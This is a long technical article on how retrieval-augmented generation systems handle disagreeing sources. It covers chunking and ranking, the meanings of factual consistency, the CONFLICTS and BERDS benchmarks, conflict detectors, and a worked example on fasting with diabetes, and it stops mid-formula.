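# Factual accuracy and viewpoint diversity when retrieved sources disagree

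## What happens when a retrieval system's sources disagree

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two steps. A system first fetches documents relevant to the question, and a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, then writes an answer from them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, trace the term to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. The method is attractive because a language model's knowledge stops changing when its training ends, so on its own the model can't answer questions about a company's private files or yesterday's news. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes that work this way.

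Retrieved documents often contradict one another. Two web pages may give different dates for the same event, or two medical studies may reach opposite conclusions about the same treatment. The system still has to return a single answer, and how it handles the disagreement depends on choices its designers made at every stage, often without considering disagreement.

### From documents to an answer

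*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the procedure into an indexing phase, which takes place before anyone asks a question, and an output generation phase, which runs for each question.

Indexing software first splits every document into passages, or chunks, because whole documents are too long to search and use efficiently. The simplest method makes chunks of a fixed length that overlap, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Vector Stores* gives a default of at most 800 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or a piece of one) with an overlap of 400, so most of the text in a long document appears in two chunks.

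Short excerpts can create a disagreement that the full documents do not contain. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car. For a similar reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends storing headings, timestamps and authorship with each chunk. If the index drops the date and author, no later stage can use them to settle a conflict.

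An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the retriever compares the question's vector q with each chunk's vector c. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

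A cosine similarity near 1 means that two vectors point in almost the same direction. The formula does not account for truth, date or authorship, and it is a poor guide to which side a passage takes. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that two documents with opposing views on one topic may share most of their vocabulary, which places their vectors close together.

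Ranking usually uses more than this one score. Keyword search, which matches exact words, is better at finding names and identifiers, and many systems merge its ranking with the vector ranking. A reranker, which is a slower model, then evaluates the top candidates more closely and reorders them. By default, OpenAI's file-search tool rewrites the user's question, breaks a complex question into several searches, runs keyword and vector searches, and reranks the results.

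The system keeps only the top k chunks, where k is a small number. If k is five and the top five chunks take the same side, a dissenting chunk ranked sixth has no effect on the answer, however good it is. Kim and colleagues stress that the language model cannot make up for relevant information that the retriever failed to find.

In the last step, the system puts the selected chunks and the question in the model's prompt, and the model writes the answer, often with a citation for each claim. A citation can point to an exact range of characters in a plain-text document, as Anthropic's developer guide *Citations* describes. A reader can therefore check whether the cited passage supports the claim, but not whether the model relied on it. Tang and colleagues note that a citation may only supply a source for something the model had already learned. To test whether the model relied on the passage,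 an experimenter has to remove it, or replace it with one that contradicts it, and see whether the answer changes.

In some newer systems, known as agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, rather than following a fixed sequence. It can look for more evidence when it finds a contradiction, but it can also stop once the first results look sufficient, before it has retrieved any dissenting document.

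### Three meanings of "factual consistency"

People who judge the finished answer often ask whether it is factually consistent, and the phrase can mean three things.

One is faithfulness, the agreement of the answer with the retrieved documents. In the standard calculation, which Kim and colleagues set out, a second language model breaks the answer into single statements and checks each against the retrieved chunks:

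faithfulness = number of supported statements / number of all statements

Factual accuracy is how well an answer agrees with the world. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that a faithfulness score does not measure this, because an accurate answer scores low if its claims are missing from the documents.

The remaining sense is freedom from self-contradiction. Under the strict definition in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), two claims in an answer contradict each other if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, time and measurement convention, they cannot both be true, and both still stand at the end, with neither withdrawn nor offered only as an alternative. The truth of the claims does not matter here, and *TVIR* (2026), a work on AI-written research reports, instructs judges not to assess whether claims are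 true.

The three can differ, as an invented example shows. A town opened a bridge in 1931. Someone asks a RAG system for the year, and the retriever finds two wrong answers, 1934 in a newspaper article and 1936 in a guidebook.

| Answer | Faithful to the documents | True | Free of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1934. It opened in 1936." | Yes | No | No |
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | No | Yes | Yes |
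| "The bridge opened in 1940." | No | No | Yes |
| "The bridge opened in 1931. It opened in 1940." | No | In part | No |

The first answer has a faithfulness of 2/2 if the judge accepts one supporting passage per statement as enough. Statements that are all true cannot contradict each other, but scoring rules often don't require every statement in an answer to be true. Cattan and colleagues count a response as correct if it includes the right answer, so the answer in the last row passes on accuracy but fails on both other counts.

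Cattan and colleagues show a response to a question about when the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out. It gives the correct date, 4 April 2017, and then adds that the season "was released on May 30, 2017", citing a page that makes the same error (30 May was the date of the last episode). Each sentence has a source, but the response gives the reader two release dates.

When a source is wrong, whether a model should follow it or give the correct fact depends on the job. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a model that receives a document with 2001 as Google's founding year and answers 1998. The paper classes this correct answer as a hallucination because it departs from the input. That rule is sensible for a tool that summarises contracts, where the user wants to know what is in the contract, but it would require a public search engine to repeat errors in its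 sources.

### Conflict between documents and conflict with training

In the Google example, a single document in the prompt disagrees with what the model learned in training. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls this context-memory conflict. The paper distinguishes it from inter-context conflict, in which the documents disagree with each other, and intra-memory conflict, in which a model gives different answers to the same question when the wording changes.

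In a well-known case of context-memory conflict, a search engine failed in May 2024 by advising users to put glue in pizza sauce and eat one rock a day. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the language model behind these answers had better information from its training, but RAG rests on the assumption that the retrieved text is more reliable. The system only needed to reject a bad document, because there was no dispute about glue on pizza to report.

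Conflict between documents, unlike conflict between a document and the model's training, raises the question of viewpoint diversity. Under a practical test from Cattan and colleagues, documents conflict if one person could not reasonably accept all their answers at once. A designer has more information for handling this kind of conflict, because documents have dates, authors and evidence to compare, whereas what a model learned in training usually has no record of its source. There are also more ways to go wrong, since the right response may be to choose one document, combine several, or report that the question is open. In practice the two kinds of conflict overlap. When two documents disagree, one will often match the model's training, and the model may favour it for that reason alone.

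### Agreement and variety

A designer can try to handle conflicting sources by selecting for agreement, so that the documents and the answer converge on one position. Agrawal and colleagues argue that most of the field does this without having decided to. Of 36 major RAG test sets they examined, only one deals with summarising opinions, and two more cover it in part. The rest are built on the assumption that a question has a correct answer and that contradictory material is noise. This works for questions like "What is the corporate tax rate in the United States?" But if the question is "What do small business owners think about the current tax policy?", a system that converges on one answer omits minority views and reports a consensus that does not exist.

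Agrawal and colleagues use probability to describe the difference between factual questions and questions of opinion. Let θ be the state of affairs that a question is about, and D the collection of documents. As the collection grows, the probability distribution P(θ | D) for a factual question narrows to a single point, the true state θ*. For a question of opinion, it settles into P_pop(θ), the spread of opinion in the population. More documents should therefore reduce uncertainty about factual questions but preserve a range of answers to questions of opinion, so a retriever built to reduce uncertainty will handle opinion badly. The argument is sound within its limits, but it assumes that the collection is a fair sample of the population, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. People who post in forums and publish web pages are rarely a representative sample. The division also leaves out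 many questions that fall between the two kinds. For example, whether fasting helps people with diabetes has an answer, or several for different patients, but competent researchers still disagree about it.

The opposite policy, selecting for variety, has its own drawback. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a question about Michael Jordan's birth year. One document gives 1963, the birth year of the basketball player, and another gives 1956, that of a professor with the same name. A third gives 1998, which is false, and a fourth is irrelevant. A good answer gives 1963 and 1956 as the birth years of two different people and leaves out 1998. A system that selects for variety has no basis for dropping 1998, because it differs from the other years just as they differ from each other. If the model then combines all three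 into one account, the answer becomes incoherent as well as wrong.

Neither policy can be right for every question, and the same set of documents may require both. Agrawal and colleagues criticise Cattan and colleagues for concentrating on resolving conflict rather than preserving a range of views. This criticism is only partly fair, because Cattan and colleagues ask for a neutral summary wherever the sources contain conflicting opinions, and for a single answer where one source is outdated or mistaken. In practice, it is difficult to distinguish these situations using only the documents.

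### What a system does without a rule

If the designers set no rule for conflicting sources, the system follows a default. Three defaults are common. To illustrate them with the bridge, suppose the retriever also finds a page from the town archive with the correct year, 1931, and four travel sites that copied the guidebook's 1936.

Under the first default, the system follows the majority and answers 1936, which five documents support, while two other answers have one document each. Counting works if the documents are independent. Copies add to the count without adding evidence, and old pages can outnumber a recent correction for years.

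A system may instead choose whichever document matches what the model learned in training, a habit that *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) calls confirmation bias. This protects against absurd text such as the advice about glue, but it also defeats much of the purpose of retrieval, which is to supply what the model has not learned or has learned wrongly. The reader sees only a confident answer with a citation to the document that matched.

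The last default is to list every answer and say that the bridge opened in 1931, 1934 or 1936. This keeps every view, and the system does not contradict itself if it names the source of each year. But the reader has to do the system's job of working out which year is right, usually with less information, and a copying error looks like a dispute among historians.

### The designer's tasks

Doing better than these defaults takes a series of decisions, most of which depend on earlier ones. The system has to identify the kind of disagreement, because an outdated page and a moral dispute need different handling. It has to retrieve the opposing views, including accounts that vary by country or language and that a search in one language would miss. It then has to weigh the credibility of the sources and decide how much space each view receives, since giving equal space to views with unequal evidence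 creates false balance. After that, the model has to write one answer from contradictory documents. The system also has to withstand people who plant false or one-sided material in the collection to tilt the result. The designer has to measure accuracy and balance together, because a system can improve its score on either one by sacrificing the other.

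## Identifying the kind of disagreement

If someone asks a search system how many exoplanets astronomers have discovered, the retrieved pages may give different totals because the count keeps growing and some pages are old. The system should give the latest figure. If someone asks who has the biggest airport, the pages may name different airports because "biggest" can refer to land area or passenger numbers. In that case, the system should give both answers. A program that only checks whether the answers match can't distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

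Earlier research mostly dealt with one cause of disagreement at a time. Some methods told the model to point out every disagreement, some assumed a single correct answer, and others looked for the newest information. A system in public use may face any kind of disagreement, so Cattan and colleagues proposed that it classify the disagreement before answering.

### Five categories

Their scheme has five categories, each with an expected behaviour, which approximates how a person would usually answer.

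| Category | Example question | Retrieved pages | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" | Answer directly, without expressing doubt |
| Complementary information | What is the meaning of CI in police? | "Confidential informant" and "circle inspector" | Combine the answers, without framing them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is paracetamol more effective than placebo? | Contradictory research findings | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
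| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 and 38 | Give the latest figure, with older ones as an optional extra |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The correct date and a wrong one | Give the correct answer and ignore the wrong source |

Complementary information is often hard to distinguish from conflicting opinions. For the question "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?", one retrieved page favours buses and another favours cars. Cattan and colleagues classify the pages as complementary because the answer depends on the city and one person could accept both.

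The category for opinions and research outcomes is broad enough to include both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and the question about paracetamol. A neutral summary suits the moral question. But a reader who asks about paracetamol also needs to know which trials were larger and better run, and a neutral summary can leave that out.

Classifying something as misinformation also requires deciding what is true. In their prompt to models, Cattan and colleagues illustrate misinformation with the question "What is the capital of Israel?", treating Jerusalem as correct and Tel Aviv as incorrect. Israel regards Jerusalem as its capital, but most countries do not recognise it as such. A system that followed the example would present one side of a diplomatic dispute as fact.

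### The CONFLICTS benchmark

To test models on this scheme, Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a set of 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. The questions come from existing collections that are likely to produce disagreement: 162 are yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, 146 have answers that depend on place or time, 95 concern fast-changing facts, and 55 are unambiguous.

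Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each question independently and then discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. To save reading time, the annotators were shown an answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had generated from each page, which they were told to treat as an optional hint. They could choose "Other" but never did, which Cattan and colleagues take as a sign that the scheme is comprehensive. However, the category for conflicting opinions and research outcomes is so broad that little could fall outside the scheme. The final set has 161 questions with no conflict, 115 with complementary information, 115 with conflicting opinions, 62 with outdated information and 5 with misinformation.

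The classification was difficult for models, with accuracy ranging from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that always answered "no conflict" would score 35%.

Cattan and colleagues then compared four ways of prompting a model to write the answer. The plain prompt contained only the question and the search results. In the pipeline, the model first predicted the category, then wrote the answer from a prompt that included its prediction. The taxonomy-aware prompt described all five categories and asked for the category and the answer in one pass. The oracle prompt included the true category, which shows how well a model could do if classification were perfect. Another model judged whether each answer showed the expected behaviour. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, in per cent.

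| Prompt | Conflicting opinions | No conflict | Complementary information | Outdated information or misinformation | All questions | Factual grounding, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36.2 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 74.2 | 68.3 | 96.2 |
| Pipeline | 73.3 | 74.7 | 83.3 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 96.1 |
| Taxonomy-aware | 69.8 | 71.0 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| Oracle | 87.9 | 90.1 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 89.3 | 96.8 |

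With the plain prompt, the model handled only about a third of the opinion questions as expected. Factual grounding, the share of factual sentences that the search results support, was still 96.2% over the whole set. This measure cannot detect a one-sided answer, because every sentence in such an answer may have a source.

Nearly all of the pipeline's benefit came from opinion questions. Judging from the percentages, it handled about 43 more of these correctly than the plain prompt did, but about 6 fewer of the questions with no conflict. It probably did worse on those because the model sometimes predicts a conflict where none exists and then hedges. When Cattan and colleagues read 40 failed answers, they often found needless hedging on questions with no conflict or with outdated sources. On opinion questions, the failed answers gave only one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one.

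### Newer models and stricter tests

These results have several weaknesses. Five cases of misinformation are too few to measure anything, and Cattan and colleagues suggest that there are so few because search engines already demote misleading pages. The questions were chosen to be likely to produce conflicts, so the proportions don't reflect ordinary searches. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is closely related to the model in the table, and its judgments matched people's on 89 of 100 examples. Google has since released newer models.

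Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the classification test in October 2026 with the same prompt. They used 52 questions to choose settings and tested on the other 406. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 70.0% correctly, compared with 61.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%. On all 458 questions, the older model scored 60.7%, below the published 65.3%, perhaps because Google had changed the model or because the researchers joined the search results differently.

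Khatri and colleagues also tested the effect on answers, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the writer. Their results depend heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Predicted category | True category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original study | 65.7% | 75.1% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new study | 87.9% | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, new study | 91.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% |

The true category improves scores under every judge, but the predicted category has no measurable benefit under the newest one. On opinion questions, the plain prompt scored 82.4% with the new study's main judge, so a strict judge may explain much of the original study's very low 36.2%. Raw agreement with people is a weak check on these judges. The main judge agreed with human annotators on 92% of 100 answers, but about 90% of the answers passed, so a judge that approved everything would have done almost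 as well. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

Training a model to identify conflicts may matter more than telling it the category. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to write out their reasoning before answering. Each model marks every document as supporting, partly supporting or irrelevant, names the category of conflict, and then answers or refuses. On a new benchmark of 736 questions, 37 of them with misinformation, adding the true category to the prompt raised the trained models' score for expected behaviour by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average gain of about 0.24 in the study by Cattan and colleagues. The trained models may already classify well enough, or they may have learned to answer without relying on the category. Giving untrained models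 the true category lowered their factual grounding by 0.238, so a correct label doesn't guarantee a better answer.

Mishra and colleagues also include 128 questions that lack sufficient evidence, which a system should refuse to answer. CONFLICTS leaves this case out. Cattan and colleagues removed 18 questions for which the search found nothing relevant, but a real system has to respond to such questions. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) similarly labels its test questions on conflict by whether a responsible system should answer directly, explain the disagreement or abstain.

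### Detecting conflicts automatically

A prompt that asks a large model to read all the pages is slow and expensive if it runs before every answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, reduce the cost by using a small classifier for the easy cases. Their system retrieves five documents and compares every pair, which makes ten comparisons per question. An encoder converts each document, together with the question, into a vector of 384 numbers. For documents i and j, the classifier receives

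f = [e_i ; e_j ; |e_i − e_j| ; e_i ⊙ e_j]

where e_i and e_j are the two vectors, |e_i − e_j| is the size of the difference at each position, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors position by position. Cosine similarity reduces all of this to one number. A classifier with the full list can learn from examples which differences indicate a contradiction. Wang and colleagues trained it on 2,400 labelled pairs. One part of it decides whether two documents conflict, and another decides whether the conflict is factual, temporal or a matter of opinion. When its confidence that a conflict exists or doesn't exist is below 0.7, a language model makes the decision instead.

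| Detector | Accuracy | Cost for 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 95.1% | $34.00 |
| Small classifier only | 89.2% | $0 |
| Both | 90.8% | $12.80 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the 62% saving over using the language model alone. However, the combination is only 1.6 points better than the free classifier and misses about one conflict in seven.

Identifying the type of a conflict is harder than detecting that one exists. The classifier identified the type correctly 74.3% of the time, and opinion conflicts were the most difficult. Its accuracy fell to 65.7% on naturally ambiguous questions from another collection. Part of the difficulty may come from the choice of types, since none is equivalent to complementary information.

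The system then ranks sources by credibility for factual conflicts, gives priority to the newest source for temporal ones, and presents all viewpoints for conflicts of opinion. When Wang and colleagues turned off the classification and treated every conflict as factual, the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. This supports handling each type differently, but a language model had inserted the conflicts into the test questions, which probably made them easier to recognise than natural ones. The experiments also relied on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, to write the answers and on GPT-4o to judge them.

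*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) looks for conflicts in the finished answer. A language model splits the answer into individual claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. In one example, the search engine Perplexity answered "Should we all get vaccinated?" with a strong recommendation for everyone, although some of its own sources listed exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. An ordinary faithfulness check would accept the answer because other sources support it.

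On 2,293 test cases with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method found 90% of the real conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the test set's labels. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves.

Detecting a conflict does not reveal which source is right. Liu and colleagues showed models the detected conflicts and asked them to reconsider their answers to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions with a detected conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Reconsideration is useful overall, but it can introduce errors. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but changed its answer after learning of the conflict because several authoritative-looking pages stated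 that chewing gum was illegal. The method treats all sources as equally reliable, so it could not flag those pages.

A third approach uses decision models, which return a probability for each of several fixed options without writing any text. Khatri and colleagues tested 11 of them on CONFLICTS. The models classified between 50.0% and 67.0% of questions correctly, in less than a second and for at most 41 cents per thousand questions.

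The way of asking made a large difference. Khatri and colleagues tried replacing the single choice among five categories with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pages differ and whether all their answers could be correct. If d is the probability that they differ and c the probability that all could be correct, then

P(no conflict) = 1 − d

P(complementary) = d × c

and the remaining probability, d(1 − c), goes to the other three categories. The calculation looks reasonable, but it lowered accuracy for all 11 models. One model, Jev 1.13, labelled 89 of the 102 opinion questions as complementary. It was almost as willing to say that opposing opinions could all be correct as it was for answers that really were compatible.

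Removing publication dates made no measurable difference to the models' accuracy, so they seem to recognise outdated pages by wording such as "former" or "as of". They may therefore miss an old page without such wording. When Khatri and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into one page for each of 96 questions that previously had no conflict, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified misinformation in 52% of cases and reported no conflict in 28%. It also changed its label for 9.4% of questions when the pages appeared in a different order, compared with 3.4% when the input was identical.

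### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Most of these classifiers give each question a single label, which assumes that the question is of one kind. Agrawal and colleagues argue that more evidence settles a factual question but not a question of opinion, a distinction that helps to show when this assumption fails. They call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, which evidence can reduce, and aleatoric if it comes from real variation, which evidence cannot remove.

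This difference affects what a retriever should aim for. A standard retriever, in this account, selects documents R(q) for a question q so as to maximise the reduction in uncertainty about the response Y:

H(Y | q) − H(Y | q, R(q))

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one response is possible. If 60% of shop owners support a tax and 40% oppose it, the entropy is 0.97 bits. A retriever that returns only supporters reduces the entropy to zero, so it receives the highest possible reward for hiding the opposition. A fair selection leaves the entropy at 0.97. Agrawal and colleagues point out that questions of opinion also involve some uncertainty that can be reduced, because the system may not know that the split is 60 to 40. More documents can help it learn the split, but they should not hide the disagreement.

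The division works only when a question involves one kind of disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues mention a question about shipping rates for small parcels, which can retrieve both an official price list and sellers' complaints about increases. The answer should settle on one price but preserve the variety of complaints, so a single label for the whole question is not enough.

In unsettled research, a true answer may exist, but the argument describes what happens with unlimited evidence, and a system may have only a dozen small trials. At that stage, disagreement due to ignorance looks the same as disagreement due to opinion. A system that mistakes ignorance for opinion might report each conclusion in proportion to the number of papers supporting it, when it should compare the quality of the trials.

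Sources sometimes disagree because the correct answer varies from case to case or has changed over time, rather than because of ignorance or opinion. For example, a treatment may help some patients and harm others. When a fact changes, old pages may remain online, so adding more sources does not necessarily bring a collection closer to the current answer. Agrawal and colleagues assume that opinions stay the same over time and acknowledge this as a limitation.

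### Splitting a question into claims

A system can avoid many of these difficulties by dividing the question into smaller claims and classifying each one. Cattan and colleagues use "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?" as an example of conflicting opinions or research outcomes, for which the system should summarise the sides neutrally. But the question involves some settled facts, some open research questions and at least one value judgement, and a neutral summary of the whole question could present a safety warning as one side's opinion.

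The main dangers are settled. The review *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction* warns that fasting can cause hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) in people who take insulin or drugs that make the body release more of it. Another review, *Lifestyle Medicine for Obesity in the Era of Highly Effective Anti-Obesity Treatment*, describes a higher risk of ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) for people with type 1 diabetes and for those with type 2 who take SGLT-2 inhibitors (a class of diabetes drugs). The system should state these risks directly and early, without looking for an opposing view.

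Sources can seem to conflict over the American Diabetes Association's advice on fasting. *Lifestyle Medicine for Obesity* reports that the association advises patients on SGLT-2 inhibitors not to fast. *Intermittent fasting in the treatment of type 2 diabetes* reports that the association's 2024 standards consider intermittent fasting helpful and safe in both types of diabetes. A general endorsement can be compatible with an exception for one class of drugs, but these two summaries don't show whether the endorsement covers patients on SGLT-2 inhibitors, so the system should retrieve the standards themselves.

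The size of the benefit is an open research question. *Time-Restricted Eating Improves Glycemic Control in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Nam, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight trials with 312 participants who ate only within certain hours of the day. On average, their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over roughly the previous three months, fell by 0.11 percentage points more than in the comparison groups. *Effects of time-restricted eating on metabolic panel and sleep profile* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 studies with 544 participants, but the results varied so much that it treats its averages only as a source of hypotheses.

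*Intermittent fasting in the treatment of type 2 diabetes* describes a trial of patients on insulin in which HbA1c fell by 7.3 mmol/mol over 12 weeks. A system has to convert the units before comparing this with Nam and colleagues' result. The fall equals about 0.67 percentage points, six times the average they found. The two results need not contradict each other, because the patients and the fasting schedules differed. Al Qudah, Davoudian Beni and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of intermittent fasting on HbA1c and weight*, note that little research compares patients on insulin with those on tablets. *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction* presents fasting as an alternative to ordinary calorie restriction, but not an inherently superior one. For this part of the question, the system should report each estimate with the number and type of patients, and explain what remains unknown.

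Whether a patient with diabetes should accept the risk of fasting during Ramadan for religious reasons is a value judgement. Islam exempts people who are ill from the fast, but many people with diabetes fast anyway. *Can Mini-Dose Glucagon Prevent Fasting-Induced Hypoglycemia and Preserve Fasting?* cites a study in which up to 18% of patients with type 1 diabetes had hypoglycaemia during Ramadan, and most continued to fast. More trials could measure that risk more precisely, but not how much religious observance matters to the patient. The clinical recommendations *Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes* ask doctors to give culturally aware advice that lets patients make the decision. A system can likewise state the medical risk as a fact and leave the choice to the patient.

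An answer written this way could begin with the drugs that make fasting dangerous, continue with the modest and uncertain benefits for type 2 diabetes, and suggest that patients who want to fast plan it with a doctor. It is longer than a yes or no, and the model has to split the question into separate claims, which it may do incorrectly. CONFLICTS has only one label per question, so it can't show how well a system classifies each claim.

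### The cost of a wrong label

The harm from a wrong label depends on which category the system confuses with which:

| True category | Assigned category | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Conflicting opinions | The answer casts doubt on a date that every page supports |
| Outdated information | Conflicting opinions | Old and new counts of visitors to the International Space Station appear as rival claims |
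| Conflicting opinions | No conflict | One account of the hot dog's disputed origin appears as fact |
| Conflicting opinions | Complementary information | The answer presents incompatible positions as if they fitted together |
| Complementary information | Misinformation | The system discards the airport with the most passengers because another has more land |
| Misinformation | Outdated information | The newest page wins, even if it contains the error |

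A system that mislabels an outdated page as misinformation does little damage, because it will usually still give the current answer and leave out only the history. Confusing a settled claim with an open one is more serious, because it either creates false balance or hides a real dispute.

A designer can take these costs into account by using the classifier's probabilities rather than only its top choice. Let p be the probability that a claim is settled, F the cost of presenting a settled claim as open, and S the cost of presenting an open claim as settled. The expected cost of presenting the claim as open is pF, and the expected cost of presenting it as settled is (1 − p)S. The system should therefore present it as open only if

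p < S / (S + F)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. For a warning about a dangerous drug combination, a designer might set F at four times S, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. The system would then treat the warning as disputed only if it were at least 80% confident that the dispute was real.

The rule works only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate, and Khatri and colleagues found that this accuracy varies widely between decision models. Seven of the 11 were overconfident on average. But the probabilities contained information that the top choice did not. After a false answer was inserted, most decision models seldom chose misinformation as the most likely category, but the probability they gave it usually rose. A lower threshold for that category would catch more false sources but also cause more false alarms.

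Confidence can also determine when to use a more expensive model. Khatri and colleagues sent the quarter of questions on which each decision model was least confident to Gemini 3.8 Flash. For 8 of the 11 models, the combination was about as accurate as Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost.

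## Retrieving documents that cover opposing views

A classifier can recognise a dispute only if the retriever has found both sides of it. If every retrieved page supports the same answer, the classifier will report no conflict, and the system will treat a disputed question as settled. A standard retriever has no mechanism for finding opposing views.

### Why relevance ranking misses viewpoints

A standard retriever scores each document separately, so a document doesn't score higher for adding a view that the others lack. Articles that all make the same argument can therefore fill the top k places.

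An early example comes from *Design Challenges for a Multi-Perspective Search Engine* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). In spring 2020, when masks were more controversial, a search for "Should we all wear masks?" returned articles from *The Washington Post*, the Cleveland Clinic and a Californian university that repeated many of the same arguments for masks. Chen and colleagues built a prototype that took news articles from a Google search, summarized each article's answer in one sentence, classified the answers as for or against, and displayed the two groups side by side. The prototype makes a disagreement easier to see, but it sorts the articles after the search, so it cannot add a view that the search missed.

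Recognising that two documents express the same view is also harder than comparing their wording. Chen and colleagues use the example question of whether to cycle or take a taxi to work. For that question, "Riding bike costs less" and "Taxis cost more" are the same argument, although one is about bicycles and the other about taxis. An embedding model that converts each sentence to a vector without the question cannot take this into account.

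Another limitation is that the question is represented by a single vector. If the relevant documents lie in several distant regions of the vector space, no single vector can be close to all of them. Song, Kim and Kim (2026) start from this problem in *MULTI3IR* and find that the top results concentrate on one dominant perspective.

### Measuring coverage with BERDS

*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) introduces BERDS, a benchmark that measures how often retrievers find documents covering every side of a question. It has 3,208 questions from a debate website, opinion surveys and a collection of arguments paired with counter-arguments. Each question has a list of positions, 2.3 on average. For "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?", the positions are that it will do more harm and that it will do more good.

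The main measure is MRecall@k. For a question with m positions, it equals 1 if the top k documents together express at least min(m, k) of them, and 0 otherwise. If a question has two positions and the retriever returns five documents, it scores 0 when all five express only one side, however good they are. Chen and Choi average MRecall@k over all questions and also report precision, the share of retrieved documents that express any of the listed positions.

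Chen and Choi tested several retrievers on three collections: Wikipedia, a snapshot of the web called Sphere with 906 million passages, and the top 100 Google results for each question. BM25 matches keywords, while Contriever and NV-Embed-v2 compare vectors. The last column shows coverage when they pooled the top 100 passages from each retriever except NV-Embed-v2.

| Collection | BM25, top 5 | Contriever, top 5 | NV-Embed-v2, top 5 | Pooled top 100s |
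|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.2% | 14.4% | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Sphere | 24.7% | 30.6% | 39.5% | 89.2% |
| Google results | 21.6% | 26.4% | 35.4% | 81.0% |

The best retriever covered all positions for about 40% of questions, although 67% of its documents expressed at least one position. It usually found relevant material, but often from only one side. The pooled figure of 89% suggests that the web snapshot contains the missing views and that the ranking leaves them out.

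The pooled figure is probably somewhat too high. A small language model classified whether each passage expressed a position, and its published scores imply a false positive rate of about 7%. Across several hundred passages, even a much lower rate would sometimes result in an absent view being counted as present. But such errors cannot explain most of the result, because the same model produced a figure of only 63% for the Wikipedia pool.

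A simple remedy is to retrieve more documents. NV-Embed-v2's coverage on Sphere rose from 39.5% to 55.5% when it retrieved ten passages instead of five. Contriever's top 100 passages covered every position for 83% of questions, and those questions needed 17.8 passages on average. At 100 words each, 100 passages total about 10,000 words, which current language models can easily read. However, the extra passages are less relevant on average, and a larger set may still heavily favor one view. MRecall does not measure this imbalance, because one dissenting passage among a hundred counts as full coverage.

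### The tilt towards the question's wording

When retrievers found only one of two positions, it was more often the supporting one, the position that answers yes. This could mean that the web contains more supporting documents, or that the question's wording attracts them. Chen and Choi tested the effect of wording by replacing the question with a statement of one position and searching the same collection. They measured the tilt as

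Δ = (p − n) / p

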